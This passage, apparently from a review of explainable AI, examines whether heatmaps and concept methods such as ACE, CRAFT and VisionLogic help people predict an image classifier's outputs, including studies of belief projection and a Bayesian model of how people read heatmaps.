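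A more direct test of the "where but not what" argument would keep the rule equally simple and change only how easy the feature is to see. Researchers could train one network to tell huskies from wolves by snow and grass, and another by two similar-looking backgrounds, such as snow and pale sand. If the argument is right, heatmaps should help people less with the second network, and a sentence naming the two backgrounds should restore most of the benefit. If the sentence made no difference, the problem would be that people have trouble seeing the feature even when told what to look for.

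## Named visual concepts and threshold rules

Heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If this is why people fail to predict a network's behaviour, showing them both should help. *CRAFT* gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't explain this mistake. The concept explanation marks two regions of the photograph and, for each, shows crops from other photographs that produce a similar response in the network. One set shows dirt and the other shows ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow.

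CRAFT did raise accuracy on the huskies further than any heatmap, but a later experiment with the same method found no benefit.

### How ACE finds concepts

The first concept methods could only check concepts that a person had thought of and illustrated with labelled pictures. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a program that finds the concepts itself. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each into 15, 50 and then 80 segments to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It stretches every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups the segments that produce similar responses in a late layer. It then discards segments that fit their group poorly, and each remaining group is a concept.

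ACE scores a concept by shifting the network's internal response to each photograph slightly towards the concept and counting how often the label's score rises. If it rises for 40 of 50 photographs of police vans, the concept scores 0.8. The size of the rise doesn't count, so a concept that raises the label's score slightly in every photograph can outrank one that raises it a lot in most of them.

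Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet. The police logo mattered for "police van" and the asphalt under the van did not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. Anyone who knew this could expect the network to struggle with a ball lying on an empty court.

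They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still gave the right label more than 80% of the time. A short list of parts should predict the network's labels well for these classes, since the arrangement of the parts hardly matters.

Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six pictures, and were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with human-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. People have to see what the segments have in common before they can use a concept, but participants didn't have to predict anything in these tests.

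### How CRAFT finds concepts

CRAFT, whose first author was Fel, starts from all the photographs to which the network gives a certain label, whether or not the label is right. A set with only correct outputs could hide the features behind the network's mistakes. The program cuts rectangular crops from the photographs, runs them through part of the network, and records one layer's responses in a table $A$, with a row for each crop and a column for each unit. It then looks for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

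$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a fixed pattern of responses across the units. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Suppose a layer has three units, the pattern for snow is (2, 0, 1) and the pattern for fur is (0, 1, 1). A crop with the responses (4, 3, 5) then contains two parts snow and three parts fur, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5). ACE would have to put this crop in one group or the other. CRAFT shows people a concept by displaying the crops that contain the most of it.

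To find out how much each concept matters, the program multiplies the amount of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1 and passes the result through the rest of the network. It does this many times. The importance of concept $i$ is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

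Here $Y$ is the score, $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others.

This measure includes the effects a concept has in combination with others, but it doesn't show how the concepts combine. If a network needs both snow and a dark muzzle for a high "wolf" score, so that $Y = M_1 M_2$, each concept has an importance of 4/7, or 0.57. If either one is enough for a second network, so that $Y = 1 - (1 - M_1)(1 - M_2)$, each concept's importance is also 0.57. The two networks could give different outputs for a pale-muzzled dog on snow, and the importance scores wouldn't help anyone predict which output a given network would produce.

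CRAFT also makes a heatmap for each concept to show where it appears in a photograph. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can split it into narrower ones by repeating the procedure at an earlier layer. In a test with 37 people who had no training in machine learning, splitting concepts this way raised their success at finding the odd crop out from 61% to 67%. The gain for 36 experts was similar but not statistically significant.

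### What CRAFT did for prediction

The CRAFT team repeated Colin and colleagues' test. One group saw ACE's concepts, another saw only CRAFT's crops, and a third saw the crops with maps of where each concept appeared. Each group had 22 to 32 people. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, with the published utility score in brackets.

| Training condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
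|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, crops only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

On the huskies, CRAFT's crops alone did about as well as the best heatmaps alone, and using both kinds of information added another 10 points. That fits the idea that people need to know both what and where. On the leaves, though, the full version of CRAFT beat the best heatmap method by only one point, which could easily be chance.

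The baseline and heatmap scores are identical to the decimal to those in Colin and colleagues' experiment. The CRAFT team apparently recruited new people only for the three concept groups and compared them with participants from the earlier study. The platform, pay and screening were the same, but the two groups took part at different times, so some of the difference in scores may not be due to the explanations.

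On the fox images, the ACE group scored below chance. The two CRAFT groups scored close to 50%, which is about what a person would score on that balanced test set if they could tell a real kit fox from a real red fox and expected the network to be right. Perhaps people learned something about foxes from the concepts but nothing about the network's confusion between the two species, though the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

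### How VisionLogic turns features into conditions

Neither method specifies how much of a concept is enough. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with VisionLogic, which turns a network's features into yes-or-no conditions.

It works with the last step of the network, where each feature $j$ has a value $z_j(x)$ for photograph $x$ and a weight for each label. Multiplying the value by the weights gives the feature's contributions to the scores, and each label also has a constant, listed in $b$. VisionLogic sorts the features by their contribution to the winning label $c$, largest first. It then starts from the constants and adds one feature at a time,

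$$\ell^{(r)} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{r} W_{\pi_i}\, z_{\pi_i}(x),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th feature in the sorted order and $W_{\pi_i}$ lists its weights for all the labels. It stops at the first $r$ for which $c$ has the highest score. In this invented example, the network outputs "wolf":

| Features added so far | Score for "wolf" | Score for "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| None (constants only) | 0.0 | 1.5 |
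| Snow | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Snow, muzzle | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Snow, muzzle, ears | 2.3 | 2.2 |

"Wolf" becomes the highest-scoring class once the muzzle is added, so VisionLogic keeps snow and muzzle and drops the ears. These are the fewest features needed when they are added in this order. A different order might occasionally need fewer, because a feature that adds little to the "wolf" score might greatly lower the "husky" score.

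The program repeats this for all the training photographs that the network labelled correctly. The threshold for a feature is its lowest value among the photographs of class $c$ for which the program kept it:

$$T_{c,j} = \min_{x\,:\,j \in S(x)} z_j(x), \qquad p_{c,j}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_j(x) \ge T_{c,j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of features kept for photograph $x$. If the snow feature had values of 2.5, 3.1 and 4.0 in three such wolf photographs, the threshold is 2.5. A new photograph with a value of 2.8 meets the condition, and one with 2.3 doesn't. (Some networks also have features with negative values, and for these the program uses the highest value and reverses the inequality.)

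A condition on "feature 12" means nothing to a person until they know what the feature responds to. VisionLogic uses a heatmap of the feature to propose a region $B$, made up of one or more boxes, and blurs the photograph inside it:

$$x^{\setminus B} = (1 - \mathbf{1}_B) \odot x + \mathbf{1}_B \odot G(x).$$

Here $G(x)$ is a blurred copy of the photograph and $\mathbf{1}_B$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The program accepts the region only if the condition holds for the original, $p(x) = 1$, and fails after blurring, $p(x^{\setminus B}) = 0$. Suppose blurring a small patch of snow lowers the value from 2.8 to 2.6. The condition still holds, so the program adds weaker parts of the heatmap to the region and tries again. If blurring the whole foreground lowers the value to 1.9, the condition fails and the program accepts that region. People can then look at the accepted regions in many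 photographs and work out what they have in common.

### Whether the conditions make a short rule

For ResNet-50, one feature was enough to reproduce the output on at least half of the photographs. Swin-T, a newer kind of network called a transformer, typically needed seven. A one-condition rule seems well suited to people, since instructions help them most with rule-based categories.

But the rule is simple to apply only for someone who can read the feature values, and a person looking at a snowy photograph can't tell 2.8 from 2.3. The features also don't correspond exactly to things people have words for. One feature responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, and two different features responded to fox ears.

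The conditions alone don't determine the output either. In the example, "wolf" beat "husky" by only 0.1, so a photograph could meet both "wolf" conditions and still be labelled "husky". Geng and colleagues checked their thresholds on 50,000 new ImageNet photographs. When the program kept a feature for a photograph and had a threshold for that feature, the condition held at least 97% of the time. But the program already had the network's label, which is what a person has to predict. An earlier version of the paper, which chose its conditions differently, used them to label photographs. For one network, the first choice was the correct label 67% of the time.

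The blurring test is also fairly easy to pass. For ResNet-50, VisionLogic found an acceptable region for 116 of 129 conditions, but a search that placed boxes of about the same size at random found one for 105. The typical accepted region covered 46% of the photograph, compared with 61% for the random search. Blurring nearly half a picture will switch off many features, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a network may respond to the blur as well as to the missing content. For ViT-B/16, another transformer, the regions were smaller, covering 24% of the photograph compared with 28% for the random search.

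### The experiment with 465 people

Geng and colleagues then ran Colin and colleagues' test with VisionLogic, CRAFT, ACE, a control map and a baseline group. They used photographs of otters and beavers because the leaf photographs were no longer available. They recruited 531 people through Prolific, another online platform, and 465 passed the screening, leaving between 18 and 45 in each group. The three training sessions had 5, 10 and 15 photographs. The baseline figures in this table and the highest possible scores are approximations derived from the published utility scores.

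| | Baseline | VisionLogic | CRAFT | Highest possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 68% | 85.3% (1.25) | 60.5% (0.89) | 1.47 |
| Otters and beavers | 89% | 98.1% (1.10) | 89.4% (1.00) | 1.12 |
| Foxes | 85% | 83.8% (0.98) | 78.5% (0.92) | 1.17 |

VisionLogic did significantly better on the huskies than all four other conditions, including the baseline (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that it helped people notice that the network relied on the background.

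The otter experiment doesn't establish that VisionLogic helped people predict the network's outputs. The VisionLogic group did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups, but not significantly better than the baseline group, which saw no explanations (p = 0.16). The baseline group already predicted 89% of the outputs, which left little room for improvement. Presumably they recognised the animals and expected the network to classify them correctly. The VisionLogic group came close to the maximum, but it had only 18 people.

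On the foxes, the five conditions did not differ significantly (overall test, p = 0.058). These groups can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the baseline was 85% here and 60% in Colin and colleagues' experiment. If half of the outputs had been mistakes, as in the original, people without explanations could hardly have reached 85% unless the mistakes were easy to foresee. The new set probably contained fewer mistakes, which would make it a poorer test of whether people understand the classifier's mistakes.

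Geng and colleagues also raise a statistical problem with earlier work. Colin and colleagues had compared their groups with an analysis of variance, which assumes that scores within each group follow a bell curve and are about equally spread out. Geng and colleagues point out that *CRAFT* didn't report checking these assumptions. In their own data, many people scored close to 100%, and on the otters the spread also differed between groups, so they used tests that compare the ranks of the scores. The unchecked assumptions matter more for small gains that only just reached significance, such as the 8 to 10 points for heatmaps on the leaves. They don't make a result wrong, and the 33-point gap between CRAFT and the baseline on the huskies would be significant under any reasonable test.

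### Why CRAFT did worse the second time

CRAFT's utility on the huskies fell from 1.53 in the first study to 0.89 in the second. The change of baseline explains only a little of this, because the first CRAFT group's utility would still have been about 1.39 against the second study's baseline of 68%. Most of the fall came from people's scores with CRAFT, which dropped from 94.5% to 60.5%. With 35 people in the second group, a drop of 34 points is too large to be due to chance.

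The most likely cause is the way participants saw the explanations. Geng and colleagues presented all three methods as boxes drawn on the training photograph, so that differences in presentation wouldn't affect the comparison. But CRAFT uses crops from other photographs to show people what a concept is, and in the first study the crops alone produced a score of 1.38. A box around some snow and part of a dog is closer to a heatmap. If so, the second experiment compared how well the three methods choose regions, and it provides little evidence about how much it helps people to know what the network uses. It also didn't test the thresholds, since participants saw VisionLogic's boxes but not its conditions.

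The photographs and participants also differed, and Geng and colleagues had to rerun CRAFT on their own material. A method with many settings may do worse when run by people who didn't develop it. In each study, the researchers' own method did best on the huskies, so an independent team should repeat the comparison with each method's original display.

### Whether people notice what a concept leaves out

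Even a well-presented concept may be imprecise, and people then have to work out what the imprecision implies about the network. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger and explained each decision with five snippets from other pictures. The participants didn't have to predict the AI's decisions, so the results are only indirect evidence about prediction.

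For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the snippets could match in five ways:

| Type of concept | What the five snippets showed | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
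| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

All the differences were significant except the one between generalised concepts and concepts with the wrong action. But these two kinds of concept suggest different things about the AI. An AI that treats everyone on the tracks alike should handle a person kneeling there, whereas one that classifies every walker as standing might make mistakes whenever the difference between walking and standing matters. To predict an AI's decisions, one would need to tell these two cases apart.

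People may have given equal ratings because they noticed the wrong action but decided that it made no difference to the danger. But fewer than 40% of their descriptions of these concepts mentioned an action, while more than 90% mentioned the tracks. When people commented on variety among the snippets, they nearly always treated it as a fault. Müller suggests that a caption such as "being on tracks" might help people see what varied snippets have in common. *CRAFT* makes a similar suggestion because some groups of crops are hard to name.

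In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied a feature that shouldn't matter, the background. Their 59 participants rated a similar simulated AI, whose five concept images either kept constant or varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background. If every concept image has the same background, the AI is probably relying on it, like the network that relied on snow, so a careful judge should give a lower rating.

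| Feature | Same in all the concept images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI higher when its concept images kept the three relevant features, but didn't rate it lower when they also kept the same background. Only 5 of the 59 people gave clearly higher ratings when the background varied, while 14 preferred it to stay the same. When the concept images showed the wrong distance, a repeated background raised the ratings, although the AI is most likely to be using the background instead of the danger in this case. An instruction video had warned everyone that concept images can be too similar.

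The husky participants did learn about the background from CRAFT and VisionLogic, possibly because their task was different. They saw the network's mistakes and had to predict more of them, which gave them a reason to look for whatever separated the two labels. The railway participants only had to give a rating. Müller and Klausing also point out that earlier studies used features that fit into a small patch. A crop of snow contains little besides snow, whereas a picture of a person beside a railway contains several features, and the viewer has to notice which one recurs.

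They suggest that the participants may have replaced the hard question of what the AI was using with the easier question of which features matter for danger, and ignored the other features. Someone who judged the husky network this way would overlook the snow, because snow has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf.

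## Why people expect a classifier to judge as they do

The people who rated the railway AI seem to have judged it by the features that matter to people. Psychologists have studied a similar habit since the 1920s, which is that we tend to assume others think and choose as we do. Belief projection is this habit applied to a classifier. It shapes people's predictions before they see an explanation, so an explanation of a classifier's error has to overcome it.

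### Predictions without an explanation

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 would give to each of 150 photographs. They described the network to participants as a robot that had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. It had labelled 50 photographs correctly and 100 wrongly. For the photographs it got wrong, the options were the true label and the network's label, such as "barn" and "flagpole" for a barn with a weathervane. For those it got right, the options were the true label and one that the network often confused with it. Participants were never told whether their guesses were right.

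Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people on Mechanical Turk, excluded 25 who answered in less than a second per photograph, and divided the other 631 among 15 conditions. The conditions differed in whether people saw heatmaps, whether they saw whole example images, and whether the labels were real names or "Category A" and "Category B".

The 76 people who saw only the photographs and the real labels mostly chose the true label, whether or not it matched the network's output. They predicted 85% of the network's correct outputs but only 33% of its errors, where random guessing would have scored 50%.

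People were more likely to expect the network to judge as they would when they knew the objects well. Seven raters judged whether they could match each pair of labels to the right images. When the network was correct, the odds that people predicted its answer were about three times as high for pairs all seven raters knew as for pairs none of them knew. When the network was wrong, the odds were 60% lower for the pairs all seven knew. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so they expected the network to do so too. They were more likely to expect it to confuse a Yorkshire terrier with a silky terrier.

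Yang and colleagues used the true label as a stand-in for each participant's own opinion, so their data can't show whether people project their own beliefs onto the classifier or simply think that computers are good at recognising pictures. Either way, participants would choose the true label whenever they knew it.

Choices without a correct answer can show whether people project their own tastes onto an AI. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make nine economic choices, most of them matters of taste, and then predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. When asked how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, people gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. For each extra token a person gave, their prediction for the AI rose by about a third of a token. Trust in the AI's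 accuracy can't explain this pattern, because there is no correct amount to give. People with more experience of AI did not project noticeably less, and another 300 people projected about as strongly when they predicted other humans' choices.

Trust probably contributes too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own. Someone who only projected their own judgement onto the AI would expect it to perform as well as they do.

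People can also set their own view aside to some extent. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), researchers showed people images designed to fool a network and asked them to "think like a machine" and pick the label it had given. Across eight experiments, people could anticipate the network's labels without any explanation. Some of this may still be projection, since a pattern's faint resemblance to a familiar object may lead both the network and a person to the same label.

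Projection works whenever the person and the classifier are both right, so it is often a sensible strategy. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that people can predict even a very complex algorithm if the concept behind it comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and is one the algorithm applies as the person would. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying how it worked, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Accuracy was highest when all three conditions held and close to chance when any of them failed.

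This helps to explain the results with huskies and foxes. Snow is a single concept, and people and the network locate it in the same places, but people don't think of using it to recognise wolves. A heatmap can fix that by drawing their attention to the snow. It can't help in the same way with the network that confuses foxes if that network's concept of a kit fox differs from the viewer's.

### Choosing an explanation for a particular learner

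Yang and colleagues chose their explanations by Bayesian Teaching, a method that picks whatever is most likely to lead a simulated learner to the intended conclusion. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula:

$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}.$$

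$\Theta$ is what the learner should come to believe, such as "the network will output 'flagpole'", and $x$ is a possible explanation. $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$ is the probability that the simulated learner believes $\Theta$ after seeing $x$. $P(x)$ is any preference the teacher had beforehand, such as one for simpler explanations. The result, $P_T(x \mid \Theta)$, is the probability that the teacher chooses $x$.

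In the experiment, each set of examples contained two images from each of the two categories. The simulated learner compared the new photograph $d$ with both pairs:

$$f_L = \frac{f(d \mid \tau^{*})}{f(d \mid \tau^{*}) + f(d \mid \tau)}.$$

The pair $\tau^{*}$ comes from the category that the network chose, and $\tau$ comes from the other one. The function $f$ measures how well the photograph fits in with a pair, using features from ResNet-50 itself. Suppose the network has labelled the barn "flagpole" and the teacher has three sets to choose from, with no preference beforehand. The numbers are invented:

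| Set of examples | Fit with the flagpoles | Fit with the barns | Learner's belief in "flagpole" | Chance that the teacher picks the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin poles on roofs, barns without weathervanes | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Poles in a field, barns at a distance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Flags in close-up, barns with weathervanes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The last column divides each belief by the sum of all three, 1.6. Yang and colleagues gave some groups "helpful" sets, for which the simulated learner's belief was above 0.8. Other groups got "random" sets, whose values ranged from 0 to 1, so about half of them led the learner to the wrong answer. Researchers have since used the method to choose examples for radiologists.

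The simulated learner's formula treats both labels as equally likely at the start, whereas most people expect the network to judge as they do and so start out favouring the true label. If someone begins 80% sure that the network will say "barn", a set that makes the simulated learner 80% sure of "flagpole" leaves this person evenly split between the two. This difference may be why the learner's belief predicted people's answers when the network was right but not when it was wrong.

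The same principle produced the heatmaps, with parts of one photograph in place of whole images. The program covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks, each of which left different areas visible, and recorded the probability $g_i$ that the network gave to the label with mask $m_i$. The heatmap is the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

If the network gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.9 when only the weathervane is visible and 0.1 when only the barn door is visible, the weathervane's mask gets nine times the weight of the barn door's. This is nearly the same as RISE, an existing heatmap method.

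### What heatmaps and examples changed

The main comparison was between the 76 people who saw no explanations and the 66 who saw helpful examples and heatmaps. For reference, the last two columns show two simple strategies.

| Photographs | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps | Always expects the true label | Always expects an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% | 0% |
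| 100 that it got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% | 100% |
| All 150 | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% | 67% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 5 points because they helped people predict errors more than they hurt predictions of correct outputs, and because the test contained twice as many errors as correct outputs. If the same rates held for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 80% without explanations and 75% with them. Explanations would raise accuracy only for a classifier that was wrong on more than about 36% of photographs.

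Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that researchers should test explanations only where people start with wrong beliefs about the classifier, since an explanation can't improve a belief that is already right. That is reasonable for measuring the benefit, but in practice people also see explanations for photographs they would have predicted correctly without them, and the explanations did some harm on those photographs.

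Across all 15 conditions, heatmaps and examples had different effects. Heatmaps raised the odds of predicting an error by about 54% and lowered the odds of predicting a correct output by about 43%. They helped most with errors in familiar categories. Someone who knows what a barn looks like can see that a heatmap centred on the weathervane is odd, but can't judge which part of a terrier the network should have used without knowing how to tell it from other terriers.

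Whole examples made no significant difference on average. But compared with random examples, helpful ones roughly doubled people's odds of predicting a correct output, though they did not significantly help with errors. Examples helped most with correct outputs from unfamiliar categories, presumably because people learned from them what those categories look like. On familiar categories, examples made people worse at predicting correct outputs. Many of the random sets were misleading, so helpful sets did better partly because bad examples did harm.

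Yang and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce belief projection, and people did choose the true label less often. But with examples and heatmaps, the odds of choosing it fell about as much when the network was right (35%) as when it was wrong (39%). If people had learned to tell when the network would go wrong, the fall on errors should have been much larger. The comparison is rough because the wrong options also differed between the two kinds of photograph, but the results look more like a general rise in suspicion than a better ability to predict the network's errors.

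The explanations could also leak the answer. People had to predict the network's output for a photograph while seeing a heatmap of that photograph, which the program had made for the actual output. The program had also selected the helpful examples to point to that output. If the heatmap highlighted a weathervane, for example, people could guess that the network had answered "flagpole".

A follow-up study, *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), gives some evidence that heatmaps can do more than raise suspicion. It tested 160 people on 89 photographs, some of them "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy to identify but networks confidently mislabel. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled an accordion "breastplate". The accuracies below are for a typical participant and category, calculated from the coefficients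 of the published statistical model.

| Photographs | No explanation | Heatmaps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Errors on natural adversarial photographs | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Heatmaps helped with errors more than examples did, and adding examples to heatmaps brought no further gain. (Folke and colleagues describe the heatmaps' benefit on adversarial photographs as about four times that of examples, but the coefficients imply a little over twice.)

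Heatmaps halved the odds that people chose the true label, both when the classifier was right and when it made ordinary errors, which again suggests that they made people more suspicious in general. On adversarial photographs, the odds fell by nearly two-thirds, so people seem to have picked up something specific to the photograph. Folke and colleagues suggest that the network relies on stranger features in these photographs and that heatmaps show this.

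### Comparing the heatmap with one's own

According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, by three of the same researchers, people predict a classifier's label by comparing its heatmap with the ones they would have drawn themselves. The less it resembles the one for their own label, and the more it resembles the one for another label, the less they expect the classifier to agree with them.

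The theory starts from Bayes' rule. For a photograph $x$ with heatmap $e$, the probability that a person expects label $c$ is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}.$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is what people expect without a heatmap, so this is where belief projection comes in. The other factor depends on the similarity $s_c$ between the heatmap and the average map that people draw for label $c$:

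$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda(1 - s_c)}, \qquad s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}.$$

On the right, $e_i$ and $h_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in the heatmap and in the drawn map. (The $e$ with an exponent is the mathematical constant.) The similarity is 1 when the maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalization, under which a response learned for one thing carries over less to another the more the two differ. The exemplar model of category learning uses the same curve. The constant $\lambda$ sets the curve's steepness.

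Suppose the photograph of the barn has only three regions: the building, the weathervane and the sky. The heatmap gives them 0.5, 1 and 0. People asked to mark the barn would draw (1, 0, 0), and people asked to mark a flagpole would draw (0, 1, 0). The similarities are then 0.45 for "barn" and 0.89 for "flagpole". With $\lambda = 4$, and a person who begins 80% sure of "barn", the formula gives "flagpole" a probability of

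$$\frac{0.2\,e^{-4(1-0.89)}}{0.2\,e^{-4(1-0.89)} + 0.8\,e^{-4(1-0.45)}} \approx 0.60.$$

The heatmap has raised the person's expectation of "flagpole" from 20% to 60%.

Dividing the formula for one label by the formula for the other shows what drives the change:

$$\frac{P(a \mid e, x)}{P(b \mid e, x)} = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)}\; e^{\lambda (s_a - s_b)}.$$

Only the difference between the two similarities matters. If the heatmap marked nothing but the sky, it would resemble neither drawn map, and the person would still be 80% sure of "barn". The theory allows a heatmap to shift people from one label to another, but it doesn't account for people inferring that a network relying on the sky is probably making an error.

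To test the theory, the researchers used the 89 photographs from the follow-up, 59 of which ResNet-50 had mislabelled. They had 41 people predict its outputs without heatmaps and 46 predict them with heatmaps. Another 65 people drew the comparison maps for the true labels, and 72 drew those for the wrong labels. People given the true label had to enclose the object, while those given the wrong one had to enclose what they believed the robot had looked at. This difference in instructions may have affected the maps.

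The researchers registered six hypotheses in advance, and the data supported all of them. Without heatmaps, people expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time. Heatmaps raised the accuracy of people's predictions from 33% to 47% when the network was wrong, and lowered it from 86% to 83% when the network was right. The theory reproduced this pattern without information about when the network was wrong. It also matched people's answers better than versions that ignored the heatmap, compared the maps by raw pixel differences, or replaced Shepard's curve with one that didn't fall steadily.

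Across the photographs, the theory's predictions correlated with people's accuracy at 0.86, in an analysis the researchers had not registered in advance. The correlation overstates how well the theory explains the effect of heatmaps, because the theory starts from the answers that the group without heatmaps gave for each photograph. Photographs on which the classifier is easy to predict without a heatmap tend to be easy with one.

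A better measure is how much the theory improves on repeating those starting answers. Its average squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024). Given the published spread of the changes in accuracy, this implies that the typical error fell from about 19 percentage points to about 15.

General suspicion of the classifier would explain much of this improvement. People with heatmaps chose the true label about 10 percentage points less often on average. A model that ignored what the heatmap showed and subtracted 10 points from the prediction for every photograph would lower the squared error by about 0.011, three-quarters of the theory's reduction. The researchers did not test such a model. Their data are therefore good evidence that heatmaps make people expect less agreement with the classifier, but weaker evidence that people get there by comparing maps as the formula describes.

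Other signs also suggest that people judge explanations by comparing them with their own. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls this "explanation confirmation bias". The researchers noticed it in themselves while evaluating heatmaps of text, when they thought highly of heatmaps that marked the words they would have marked. Müller reports that people tend to infer that an AI is correct when its heatmap marks informative parts of the image. This inference can be wrong when a network uses the right part of the image but still gives the wrong label, as with the foxes. Heatmaps lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs in the test of the 2022 theory.

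### Telling a warning from a lesson

A heatmap can thus improve people's predictions in two ways. They may learn from it how the classifier decides, or learn only that it doesn't judge images as they do. Knowing only that it judges differently can help someone decide which outputs to double-check, for instance, but it doesn't let them predict which photographs the classifier will get wrong.

The mix of photographs in a test determines how much a warning is worth. Suppose people can recognise everything and expect an error on a share $q$ of the photographs, chosen at random. On a test like Yang and colleagues', where two-thirds of the outputs are errors, their accuracy is

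$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-q) + \tfrac{2}{3}q = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}q,$$

so the more suspicious they are, the better they do. On a balanced test, their accuracy is 50% whatever the value of $q$. Colin and colleagues' husky test was balanced and withheld the heatmaps, and people who had trained with Grad-CAM still predicted 82.5% of the outputs. A warning alone can't explain that score, so these people must have learned something about the snow.

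With only two labels, however, a person who correctly expects an error automatically gets the wrong label right. An experiment with three labels would separate the two effects more clearly. Researchers could train a network on photographs in which wolves always stand on snow, huskies on grass and foxes on sand, so that it learns to go by the background. People would study new photographs with the network's outputs, half of them wrong, in one of four groups:

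- with heatmaps
- with heatmaps that belong to other photographs
- with a written warning that the network makes many mistakes and often relies on things people would ignore
- with the photographs and outputs alone

Everyone would then predict the network's outputs on another balanced set, without seeing heatmaps. For a husky on snow, a person who had learned the rule would predict "wolf". A person who had only become suspicious would reject "husky" but have to guess between "wolf" and "fox", and would be right about half the time. If the heatmap group predicted more errors than the group given only photographs and outputs, but was no better than the group given the written warning at naming the wrong label the network gave, the heatmaps would have worked only as a warning.

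The 2022 theory needs a different test because it concerns people who see the heatmap while they predict. Researchers could show participants heatmaps that mark only an area irrelevant to both labels, such as the sky above the barn. Under the theory, these heatmaps should not change people's answers. If participants still predicted the true label less often, the formula would need an extra term for suspicion.

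## Similar images compared with feature explanations

The simplest way to explain a classifier is to show people photographs that it treats alike. Heatmaps helped people predict ResNet-50's errors more than whole example images did, but in several other experiments plain images worked at least as well as explanations that show features. Participants made very different kinds of predictions in these experiments, and in only one did they predict what label a classifier would output.

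### Which photograph activates a unit

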